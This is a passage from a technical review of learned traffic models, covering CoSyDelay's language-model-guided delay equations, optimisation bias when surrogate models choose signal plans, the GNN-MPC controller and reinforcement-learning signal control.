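The law made the estimates worse when there were many sensors. It kept them from collapsing when there were few, but the error of 0.351 was hardly better than the 0.371 from always predicting the average density in the 30% test. A penalty on uneven density, which is not based on a traffic law, gave worse estimates than no penalty, so the benefit came from this particular law. Following the law more strictly did not improve the estimates. A Kalman filter, which simulates the road with the same law and corrects the simulation at each measurement, had an error of 0.661 with 90% of the sensors withheld.

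The withheld sensors were on the same road at the same time as the others, so the test covered new locations but not new traffic conditions. Lazareva and Tarakanov also warn against treating the results as evidence for networks with signalised intersections, which their single-road law does not describe.

*Multi-Class Traffic Assignment using Multi-View Heterogeneous Graph Attention Networks* builds conservation of traffic into a learned model by penalising any difference between the traffic entering and leaving a junction. But *From Optimization to Prediction* (2025) points out that this local balance does not guarantee that the predicted flows meet the demand for trips. If every predicted flow were 10% too low, inflow would still equal outflow at every junction.

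Constraints may not always be necessary. *Learning traffic flows* (2025) reports that a graph network that learns traffic assignment from data achieves high accuracy under unfamiliar road capacities and speed limits.

### Conservation by construction

A model can be designed to make violations of traffic theory nearly impossible, instead of penalising them. *Learning Traffic Flow Dynamics with Stochastic Physics-Informed Neural Cellular Automata* (Bragone and Barreau, 2026) compares two networks on a simulated ring road divided into cells. One directly predicts what every cell will contain next, so it can create or delete cars by mistake. The other predicts only each car's speed, and a fixed rule then moves the car forward by that many cells.

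Both trained on roads of 100 cells with 10, 15 or 20 cars. The tests included roads of 50 and 150 cells. The 50-cell road tested heavier traffic, because putting the same number of cars on half the road doubles the density. The figures below are for the harder of two simulated driving rules, in which drivers also adapt to the speed of the car ahead.

| Road length | Error, direct prediction | Error, speed prediction |
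|---|---|---|
| 100 cells, as in training | 0.128 | 0.007 |
| 50 cells | 0.407 | 0.042 |
| 150 cells | 0.050 | 0.005 |

The constraint made the network far more accurate on every road, but did not make it less sensitive to the change. On the short road, the constrained network's error rose sixfold, while the other network's error roughly tripled.

A random version of the constrained model also reproduced the relation between density and flow on a simulated 1,000-cell road without traffic lights, with errors of about 5% for the harder rule and 1.5% for the simpler one. The local design probably explains much of this accuracy. Each car's speed depends only on a short stretch of road around it, and some training runs began with cars lined up bumper to bumper, so a crowded road consists largely of local situations that appeared in training. Like ratio inputs, the local design turns some extrapolation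 into interpolation.

### CoSyDelay: an equation found by a language model

The most transparent option is an explicit equation. Symbolic regression searches for one by trying different formulas, instead of only fitting the coefficients of a formula chosen in advance. Xie and colleagues' method, CoSyDelay, uses the language model GPT-4.1 mini to propose the formulas.

The language model writes 20 formulas with unspecified coefficients. A numerical optimiser then fits the coefficients separately for each turning movement at the intersection. A checking program scores each formula by its average R², plus 1 if the formula satisfies seven principles of traffic delay. The language model receives each formula with its accuracy and a list of the principles it violates, and writes a revision. The best 20 of the old and new formulas go on to the next round. After ten rounds, the final formula is chosen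 using validation data.

The checking program was essential. When the researchers removed it from the search and only described the principles to the language model, the average score stayed below 1 at all six intersections, so the selected formulas still broke at least one principle. The language model mattered less, since replacing it with a conventional genetic algorithm only lowered the average score from 1.82 to 1.78.

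The table lists the seven principles and compares them with the Highway Capacity Manual's delay formula, where y is the flow ratio, λ the green ratio and C the cycle length.

| Principle | Requirement | Does the manual's formula meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Required variables | The formula contains y, λ and C | Yes |
| Flow ratio | Delay never falls as y rises | Yes |
| Green ratio | Delay never rises as λ rises | Yes |
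| Unit consistency | At fixed y and λ, delay is proportional to C | No |
| Low flow | As y approaches 0, delay approaches a finite value of 0 or more | Yes |
| Non-negativity | Delay is finite and never negative | Yes |
| Zero green | As λ approaches 0, delay grows without limit | Yes |

The program checks some principles algebraically. It checks non-negativity and the effects of flow and green at sampled points with flow ratios from 0.001 to 2, green ratios from 0.02 to 0.95 and cycles from 30 to 240 seconds. These ranges extend beyond the training data. Outside that data, the program can check only the shape of the formula, because it has no delays to compare with the predictions.

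For the first of the six intersections, the search selected this equation:

d = a₁ · C · y^a₂ · (1/λ − 1)^a₃ · exp(a₄ y/λ)

The factor a₁C sets the scale in seconds. The next factor makes delay rise with traffic, and (1/λ − 1) is the ratio of non-green to green time. The exponential makes delay rise faster as the degree of saturation, y/λ, increases. Each movement has its own four coefficients, all of which must be positive. For through traffic from the south, they are 0.297, 0.463, 0.560 and 0.083. With the example lane's 90-second cycle, flow ratio of 0.4 and green ratio of 0.5, the equation gives 26.7 × 0.654 × 1 × 1.069, or 18.7 seconds.

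### Whether the principles are true

The rule that delay must be proportional to cycle length is doubtful. Xie and colleagues derive it from units. If delay is in seconds and cycle length is the only input in seconds, doubling the cycle must double the delay. But a real intersection has other durations, such as the two seconds between departing vehicles and the length of the analysis period. In the manual's formula, only uniform delay is proportional to cycle length. Incremental delay, which comes from random arrivals and overload, doesn't depend on cycle length when y and λ are fixed.

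The difference between the formula and proportional scaling is small in light traffic and large in heavy traffic. Lengthening the example lane's cycle from 90 to 120 seconds raises the formula's delay from 26.1 to 32.4 seconds, compared with 34.9 if delay grew in proportion to cycle length. At X = 1.1, the same change raises the formula's delay from 84 to 91 seconds, compared with 112 under proportional growth.

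At the earlier intersection with 12 seconds of lost time, the manual's formula gives about 3 seconds less delay with a 130-second cycle than with a 70-second one in the ordinary peak. The learned equation gives 63 to 85% more delay for the longer cycle, depending on which of the 12 fitted sets of coefficients is used. The longer cycle improves the green ratio, but a₄ would have to be about 6 for that to outweigh the effect of delay being proportional to cycle length, and the largest fitted value is 1.12. If the manual's formula is right for this intersection, using the learned equation would lead to the wrong choice of cycle length.

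The low-flow principle is too loose because it allows the learned equation to give zero delay when traffic vanishes, which Xie and colleagues accept as a valid special case. Even with no other traffic, a driver can arrive on red. At a fixed-time signal with a 90-second cycle and 45 seconds of green, a lone driver arriving at a random time waits about 11 seconds on average.

### What the principles leave open

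Even if all seven principles were true, an equation could satisfy them and still be badly wrong outside its data. In the earlier extrapolation example, the training data end at X = 0.8. Suppose the CoSyDelay equation matches the delay formula exactly at X = 0.7 and X = 0.8. It then predicts between 40 and 45 seconds at X = 1.1, depending on how the fit divides the effect of traffic between a₂ and a₄. The formula gives 84 seconds there and the straight line gave 39, so the equation is at most six seconds closer to the formula than the straight line was.

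The same data would give no information about a₃, because λ is always 0.5 in them, which makes (1/λ − 1) equal to 1. Any positive value of a₃ would fit the data and satisfy the principles.

Some of the published coefficients are also odd. For right turns from the west, a₃ is 0.001 and a₄ is 0.03, so the equation only barely follows the rule that less green means more delay. With a flow ratio of 0.2, halving the green ratio from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the predicted delay by 1.3%. In the manual's formula, the same cut roughly triples the delay, from 15 to 46 seconds.

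One likely reason is that the simulations supplied only the average delay for each approach. At this intersection, each approach has three movements, so 12 coefficients are fitted to a single series of delays. Many combinations of coefficients can fit the average delay well while dividing it wrongly between movements. This error matters only when an engineer wants to move green time from one movement to another.

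### Results in ordinary and oversaturated traffic

Xie and colleagues tested their equations on two simulated standard intersections and four intersections on Bowen Bridge Road in Queensland, Australia. The Queensland traffic volumes and signal timings came from the field, but all the delays were simulated. On 2,853 ordinary test cases, the equations beat every tested version of three classical formulas: Webster's, the manual's and Akçelik's.

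The comparison with machine learning was closer. Among 12 methods ranked on three error measures, random forest came first with an average rank of 2.75, and CoSyDelay came second with 3.33.

Requiring formulas to satisfy the principles may reduce accuracy. Given ten minutes each, two other symbolic regression programs, Operon and PySR, found more accurate formulas than CoSyDelay. Operon's average error (RMSE) was 3.2 seconds and CoSyDelay's was 3.9. But no formula from either program satisfied all seven principles, and the manual's formula would not either. The published results do not show which principles the Operon and PySR formulas broke.

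That drawback would be acceptable if the constrained equations performed better in unfamiliar traffic. To test this, the researchers kept the equations and coefficients fixed and applied them to 3,644 additional cases in which X was at least 1. The table gives averages over the six intersections.

| Method | Ordinary traffic, RMSE (s) | Oversaturated traffic, RMSE (s) | Oversaturated traffic, R² |
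|---|---|---|---|
| CoSyDelay | 3.9 | 3.8 | 0.841 |
| Manual's formula, calibrated | 6.7 | 5.4 | 0.265 |
| Manual's formula, standard | 9.8 | 9.7 | −0.025 |
| Random forest | 3.9 | not reported | not reported |

The RMSE, in seconds, is about 30% lower than that of the best classical formula, a more modest improvement than the R² values of 0.841 and 0.265 suggest. More importantly, the oversaturated test leaves out Operon, PySR and all the machine-learning methods, including random forest, so it cannot show that equations extrapolate better than black-box models or that the seven principles help. Operon and PySR would be the most informative additions because they also produce explicit equations, but without the principles.

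The classical formulas may also have been poorly calibrated. At one Queensland intersection, calibration lowered the manual formula's R² on ordinary test data from 0.45 to −2.2, and Webster's formula did worse with calibration than without it at five of the six sites. A calibration that can keep the original constants should rarely make a formula that much worse on similar data.

No method in the table had a larger error in oversaturated traffic than in ordinary traffic, which is also surprising. Perhaps X was only slightly above 1 in most cases. The definition of delay may also have made the test easier. Delay is measured for one hour after a 15-minute warm-up, and it excludes time lost after that hour and time spent waiting to enter the network. In the example lane at X = 1.1, about 112 vehicles would be queueing after 75 minutes. If the road had room for 28, more than 80 would be waiting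 outside the simulated network, where their delay would not count. The equations may predict this truncated delay well and still miss much of the delay drivers would experience.

In a further test, Xie and colleagues kept the form of each equation but refitted its coefficients at the other five intersections. The average R² was 0.856, against 0.790 for the calibrated version of the manual's formula. Refitting requires data from the new site, so this test gives little evidence of how the equations would perform under a plan that has never run. The results are also hard to reconcile with those of the ordinary tests. The standard version of the manual's formula has no coefficients to refit, so its average R² should be the same in both, but it is −0.05 in the ordinary tests and 0.26 here.

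### Choosing plans at new junctions

The most practical test used SUMO models of three junctions in Beijing, Chengdu and Tianjin, each under five traffic conditions. The researchers used each delay model to choose the candidate signal plan with the lowest predicted delay, then simulated that plan with 20 random seeds. CoSyDelay used the equation and coefficients from the first intersection without refitting.

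Its plans led to an average delay of 93.8 seconds per vehicle, compared with 119.5 for the standard classical formulas and 172.2 for the calibrated ones. Calibrating the classical formulas to one site thus increased the average delay at other sites by 44%, although the poor calibrations at the original sites may explain part of this increase.

This test is better evidence for the equation than the oversaturated test, because it measures the result of a decision at junctions that were not used in the fitting. However, the three standard formulas have identical averages at every junction, as do the three calibrated ones, so the formulas within each group evidently chose the same plans. The test therefore compares three sets of choices rather than seven. Random forest is again missing from the comparison.

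Xie and colleagues do not describe the candidate plans or report the delay under the best one. The equation may have performed best because it predicts delay well, or because it favours short cycles, which happened to suit these junctions. Simulating every candidate would help to distinguish these explanations and would show how much delay choosing the best plan could have saved.

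## Using a learned model to choose signal timings

Choosing the plan with the lowest predicted delay, as in the CoSyDelay test at the three Chinese junctions, creates its own distribution shift. This selects for good plans but also, as in the earlier discussion of regret, for plans whose delay the model underestimates. The model's errors therefore tend to be larger for the selected plans than for randomly chosen ones, and are mostly underestimates, even if the traffic and the permitted timings are the same as in training.

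### The size of the bias

Suppose a search compares N plans with the same true delay, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The search then picks the plan with the most negative error.

Let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A single error is above −xσ with probability Φ(x), and all N errors are above it with probability Φ(x)^N. The error of the chosen plan is therefore below −xσ with probability

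1 − Φ(x)^N

For one randomly chosen plan, the probability of an underestimate of more than 3.9σ is about 1 in 21,000. Among 12,000 plans, the chance of at least one such error is 44%. The expected error for the chosen plan is about −3.9σ. If σ is 3 seconds, this plan looks on average nearly 12 seconds better than it is, and the city gains nothing by choosing it.

The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 1.5σ for 10 plans to 2.7σ for 200 (the number in the Beijing example) and 3.9σ for 12,000. Halving σ halves the bias, so a more accurate model helps more than a shorter list of candidates.

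The result is better when plans differ in quality, as real plans do. Suppose true delays have a standard deviation of 6 seconds across the 12,000 plans, independent of the model's errors, which have a standard deviation of 3 seconds. Predictions then have a standard deviation of √(36 + 9), or 6.7 seconds, and the lowest one is about 26 seconds below the average. On average, 36/45 of that gap is real, so the chosen plan's true delay is about 21 seconds below that of an average plan. The model underestimates the chosen plan's delay by the remaining 5 seconds or so.

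An error that all plans share does not affect which plan is chosen, as with Model 2 in the earlier scoring example. If the plans are equally good and the errors for every two plans have correlation ρ, the expected bias relative to the shared error is 3.9σ√(1 − ρ), or 1.7σ when ρ = 0.8.

In practice, similar plans tend to have similar errors. If the 12,000 plans consist of 100 groups of near-duplicates, the search effectively compares 100 errors, and the bias falls to 2.5σ. But when errors vary smoothly between plans, an algorithm that improves plans step by step can follow decreasing predictions into a region where they are too low, which random sampling would reach only by chance.

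### Sixteen models of Warsaw

In *Investigating performance of neural networks and gradient boosting models approximating microscopic traffic*, Gora, Brzeski and colleagues (2018) measured this effect on simulated traffic in Warsaw's Stara Ochota district. They trained 16 models to predict the total waiting time at red lights from the offsets of 21 junctions, each a whole number from 0 to 119 seconds. Nothing else about the signals or the traffic varied. They used 85,336 simulations with random offsets for training and another 20,000 for testing.

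Eight of the models were neural networks. The other eight used LightGBM, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The average error on the random test plans was about 1.7–2%.

The researchers then used each model in a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of 120 plans and repeatedly combines and alters the ones with the lowest predicted waiting time. A search of 100 rounds evaluates about 12,000 plans. At 30 seconds per plan, this would take 100 hours with the simulator, but it took less than 20 minutes with the models.

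For each model, the researchers ran 2,520 searches with various settings, selected 20 and simulated the 100 best-looking plans from each. On these plans, the average error was above 2.16% for 14 of the 16 models and reached 12.9% for one. The largest single error was 21.5%. Most models predicted too little waiting time. Neural networks with ReLU units almost always did, while the errors of those with tanh units were more evenly split between too high and too low. This may be because a ReLU network tends to continue a downward trend where a tanh network levels off, but the researchers did not test this.

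Assuming independent errors gives an underestimate of about the right size. An average error of 1.7–2% implies a σ of about 2.1–2.5%. Among 12,000 equally good plans, the 100 with the best predictions would have an average underestimate of 2.7σ, or 6–7%. The worst model's 12.9% is about twice that. One reason could be that half of the selected searches were chosen for having the best predicted results out of 2,520 searches, so their plans came from a pool of some 30 million.

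Every offset in these plans was within the training range, so checking each input separately would not have revealed a problem. But 21 offsets allow about 5 × 10⁴³ combinations, and Gora and colleagues suggest that random sampling produced too few plans like the best ones. Searches with different models also produced very different offsets. The district may have many good plans, or some of the apparent optima may have existed only in the models.

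The searches were still useful. Random plans had an average total waiting time of 48,923 (the paper gives no unit), and the searches found plans with predicted totals of 32,000 to 33,000. Even if the model underestimated such a plan by the full 21.5%, its true total would be about 41,000, 15% below the random average. The simulations confirmed that the plans were much better than random ones. However, random offsets are easy to beat, and the experiment did not include offsets chosen by a traffic engineer.

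### Checking the winners and retraining

The simplest protection is to simulate the most promising plans before choosing one. At 30 seconds each, 100 plans take 50 minutes on one machine. The city should then report the chosen plan's simulated benefit, preferably from runs with new random seeds, because picking the lowest of 100 noisy results introduces a small bias of the same kind.

Gora and colleagues propose adding the simulated plans to the training data and retraining the model. Each round corrects the model's errors on the plans the last search found, but the next search may find other plans that the model wrongly rates as good. They also propose averaging several models. With five models whose errors are independent, averaging would reduce σ by 55% and the bias for 12,000 equally good plans from 3.9σ to 1.7σ. But models trained on the same simulations probably share many errors. If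 their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the bias would fall only to 3.0σ. Gora and colleagues had begun work on both ideas but reported no results.

Another approach is to improve the original training sample. *A Methodology for Effective Surrogate Learning in Complex Optimization* (Harada, Alba and Luque, 2026) compared random sampling with Latin hypercube sampling for models of Málaga, Stockholm and Paris. The models took the durations of 190 to 378 signal phases as inputs and predicted a single score combining travel time, waiting time and the number of vehicles that failed to arrive, where lower is better. The table shows the results for random sampling on 10,000 random test plans. The last column converts the published rank correlations into the share of pairs of plans that the model ranked correctly.

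| Training plans | Error, Málaga | Error, Stockholm | Error, Paris | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30.5% | 31.5% | 33.0% | 62–63% |
| 10,000 | 25.9% | 28.8% | 29.0% | 70–74% |
| 100,000 | 13.6% | 18.1% | 17.8% | 82–86% |
| 1,000,000 | 9.4% | 14.2% | 13.8% | 85–90% |

The sampling method made little difference. With 10,000 plans, Latin hypercube sampling reduced the percentage error by 2 to 3 points but hardly changed the root mean squared error. With a million plans, the two methods were almost equal. Both sample evenly across all possible timings, so neither concentrates on good plans.

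Even with a million training plans, the errors are much larger than in Warsaw. These models have many more inputs, and phase durations, unlike offsets, change the capacity of each movement.

Harada and colleagues then used the models to search for good plans, with 30,000 predictions per search, and simulated only the plan predicted to be best. More training data led to better plans, but they were still slightly worse than those from a search that simulated all 30,000 candidates. Some of the chosen plans were extremely bad, scoring in the tens or even hundreds, when random plans averaged about 1.1. In Málaga, a score of 100 means that fewer than a quarter of the 1,200 vehicles arrived. A search using the simulator would be very unlikely to return such a plan, because it would also have simulated better ones. The published errors on random plans do not reflect these failures.

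Training also takes considerable computation, since a set of a million plans requires as many simulations as 33 direct searches. These models don't take demand as an input, so a city would have to repeat the simulations for each traffic pattern. Using some of the simulations on plans found by earlier searches seems more promising than spreading them all evenly, but Harada and colleagues leave retraining during the search to future work.

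### Planning again every ten seconds

A controller that replans continually depends less on any single prediction, because it soon measures what happened. The GNN-MPC controller, which Nguyen and colleagues presented in November 2026, uses the action-conditioned model described at the start to choose a phase for every junction every 10 seconds.

The model has one graph of junctions and another of the lanes at each junction. A candidate phase affects the predictions for its own junction and the predicted traffic at the next. In the Ingolstadt tests, the controller plans phases for the next 30 seconds and predicts queues for the next 60. It improves the plan one junction at a time while holding the others fixed, and accepts a change only if the predicted result improves. The final plan's predicted result is therefore never worse than the initial plan's. Nguyen and colleagues point out that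 this guarantee does not extend to real traffic, since the controller also accepts changes that look better only because of a model error.

GNN-MPC was tested in SUMO on a grid of 16 junctions and on a model of Ingolstadt with 21. In each incident, a stopped vehicle blocked one or more lanes. The main comparison was with MaxPressure, a simple rule that uses no predictions. For each phase, MaxPressure takes the queues that the phase would release and subtracts the downstream queues, then gives green to the phase with the largest difference.

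On the grid, GNN-MPC reduced average travel time by 14–16% compared with MaxPressure under mild incidents and by 26% under the most severe incidents. In Ingolstadt, most lanes at the stop line are short, so queues often extend beyond the area that lane detectors cover. The researchers therefore ran both controllers with and without a count of stopped vehicles further upstream. The table shows averages over 25 runs with 4,240 vehicles each. Travel time includes time spent waiting to enter the network, and for vehicles that had not arrived, it is measured up to the end of the test.

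| Controller | Upstream count | Travel time (s) | Trips completed | Vehicles that never entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxPressure | No | 309.5 | 3,753 | 193 |
| MaxPressure | Yes | 268.2 | 3,840 | 15 |
| GNN-MPC | No | 306.1 | 3,794 | 174 |
| GNN-MPC | Yes | 232.8 | 3,958 | 12 |

When both controllers had the same upstream measurement, which gave information about the hidden queues, GNN-MPC's travel time was 13% lower than MaxPressure's. The 95% interval for the reduction was 11 to 60 seconds, allowing for differences between the five incident scenarios. Without that measurement, the two controllers had practically the same travel time.

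The 13% could come from planning ahead rather than from the learned model. To check this, Nguyen and colleagues kept the planner, the objective and the traffic measurements but replaced the learned model with store-and-forward models calibrated on the same training runs. These treat each lane as a queue, adding arrivals and subtracting the vehicles that leave during green. In nine Ingolstadt runs, travel time was 31% higher with the basic version than with the learned model, and 34% higher with a version that also represented limited space and queues blocking upstream traffic. On the grid, they tested only the basic version, and the difference was just 3.3 seconds.

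Such a gap would not have been expected from the models' ordinary accuracy. One minute ahead, the learned model's average queue error in Ingolstadt was 0.17 vehicles per lane, compared with about 0.20 for both replacements and for assuming that nothing changes. The basic store-and-forward model predicted the upstream queues more accurately than the learned model did. But it often predicted the same upstream queues whichever phase the controller chose, so those predictions could not help with the choice.

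Nguyen and colleagues also ran a counterfactual test, simulating every available phase at one junction for a minute from each of 150 recorded traffic states. The learned model identified the best phase in 71% of cases and the store-and-forward models in 63%, a difference that could be due to chance. At junctions with mostly short lanes and upstream counts, the figures were 74% and 60%, a clearer difference. Regret did not differ reliably in either group. These results partly explain the large gap in travel time.

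### Which incidents and demands were new

None of the test scenarios appeared in the training data, but most had incidents similar to the training ones in duration and number of blocked lanes. The five main grid scenarios came from the same random generator as the training incidents. The five Ingolstadt scenarios were drawn in a similar way but with extra rules, such as requiring both incidents to last at least 15 minutes within the test.

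The grid tests also included eight incidents that the researchers specified by hand. One was on a road leading into the network, whereas all training incidents on the grid were on roads between junctions. This is the clearest case of an incident outside the training range. GNN-MPC had the lowest average travel time in this scenario, as it did in the other predefined scenarios.

The model predicted queues poorly on lanes affected by incidents. Ten seconds ahead, its average queue error on such lanes in Ingolstadt was 0.68 vehicles, compared with 0.08 for assuming that the queue would not change. Removing all explicit incident information from the model hardly changed travel time in Ingolstadt. GNN-MPC also beat MaxPressure by 22 seconds on the grid when there was no incident. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from handling busy traffic in general, and frequent new measurements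 may compensate for the model's errors around a blockage.

Demand barely varied, with a single demand profile for Ingolstadt and between 1,473 and 1,556 vehicles on the grid. Nguyen and colleagues leave testing on unseen demand to future work, so the results do not show whether the learned model would still beat a store-and-forward model with, say, 20% more traffic.

The training runs also covered a limited range of signal decisions, because MaxPressure controlled the signals. MaxPressure chooses phases according to the queues, so these runs have the same lack of overlap as a city's own timing records. The researchers added random phases to a third of the Ingolstadt training runs so that the model would also learn from decisions MaxPressure rarely makes. They did not report how the controller performs without these random phases.

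### When a better forecast does not help

GNN-MPC's model predicts how traffic responds to the signals. A forecast of arriving traffic provides only part of that information, and Long and colleagues found in their October 2026 study that improving the forecast did not improve control.

The forecasts for the nine junctions in Xuancheng had errors about 4% lower than those of the historical average for the same weekday and minute, and 8% lower for individual movements in heavy traffic. A controller used the forecasts to simulate the next 60 seconds for each combination of phases. A second version received the exact future departure times of all vehicles, and a third assumed that no more vehicles would arrive. The table shows the total time vehicles spent in queues between 7 and 8 a.m., averaged over seven test days.

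| Controller | Queueing time (vehicle-seconds) |
|---|---|
| Fixed timing | 1,069,814 |
| MaxPressure | 851,685 |
| Planning, no future arrivals | 851,022 |
| Planning, forecast arrivals | 902,821 |
| Planning, exact departure times | 879,866 |

Queueing was 6.1% higher with forecasts than when future arrivals were ignored, and 3.4% higher with exact departure times. Both 95% intervals include zero, so the study does not show that forecasts are harmful. Forecast error alone does not explain the lack of benefit, because even exact departure times did not measurably reduce queueing.

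One explanation is that the controller had few real choices. At seven of the nine junctions, all phases served the same movements, so no forecast could change the decision. The other two junctions had eight options each. A forecast of the total traffic entering a road also doesn't show how many vehicles will turn left, and left turns may need a different phase. Long and colleagues had to forecast each movement separately to make the predictions relevant to choosing a phase.

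The planner's internal model was also inaccurate. When two movements compete for the same green, it divides the capacity between them proportionally, while the test simulator serves vehicles in order of arrival. The exact times are also for departures from the start of each trip, not arrivals at the edge of the network. Better information can lead such a planner to assign more confidence to a wrong plan, although the researchers did not isolate this effect.

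The planner can use future arrivals in principle. At an artificial junction where a burst of traffic was about to join one of two similar queues, knowing about the burst reduced the planner's own estimate of cost by 61.5%. With exact departure times, roads in Xuancheng also spent 3.8% less time at least 80% full, though the interval again includes zero. Anyone who wants to improve control with a better forecaster could first test perfect forecasts, because if those don't help, a 4% improvement in accuracy is unlikely to help either.

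### Reinforcement learning and unfamiliar demand

Some controllers use reinforcement learning instead of an explicit traffic model. A neural network tries signal phases in a simulator, receives a score based on delay or queues, and learns which phase to choose in each situation. It does not predict the delay of a complete signal plan, but what it learns still depends on the traffic it was trained on.

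In an early test of this, *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019) simulated a four-way junction with demand from real detector counts. They multiplied traffic from the north by 2.5 for two hours to represent the end of a concert or match. A controller trained only on ordinary mornings performed much worse in the surge than one trained on surges, and its results were unstable, with extremely long travel times in some runs.

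Training on the surge only partly solved the problem. On ordinary mornings, travel time averaged 202 seconds under the learned controller, a third less than the 300 seconds under conventional actuated control. In the surge, it averaged 306 seconds under a learned controller trained for those conditions, only 4% less than the 319 seconds under actuated control. A different learned controller, which adjusted green times by five seconds per cycle instead of choosing phases freely, gave an average of 459 seconds, compared with 414 seconds under fixed timing.

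Rodrigues and Azevedo also found that a controller with ordinary training adapted to the surge within a couple of training episodes. But each episode is four hours of simulated traffic and the surge lasts two hours, so the city would have to anticipate the surge and train the controller for it in a simulator beforehand.

More varied training might make this unnecessary. In the March 2026 study *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, a controller trained on three patterns of origins and destinations (A, B and C) usually performed better on new patterns than one trained only on A.

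On pattern A, both learned controllers reduced delay by 11–32%, depending on the movement, compared with optimised actuated control, so the more varied training reduced accuracy little or not at all there. The varied training took longer, with performance levelling off after about 1,250 episodes instead of 500. The table shows each unseen pattern's distance from the nearest training pattern, where 0 means identical.

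| Test pattern | Distance, trained on A | Distance, trained on A, B and C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.60 | 0.35 | Varied training clearly better |
| E | 0.22 | 0.21 | About equal |
| F | 0.46 | 0.35 | Varied training better on busy movements |

Varied training helped most when it also made the training data more similar to the test data. The benefit may therefore come from training on a more similar pattern rather than from variety itself. Training a third controller on several patterns, each at least as different from D as A is, would separate the two explanations.

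The tests also left out severe overload. The researchers kept the junction's overall volume-to-capacity ratio between 0.5 and 1.05, because well above capacity most phases run to their maximum green time and all the controllers behave much like fixed timing.
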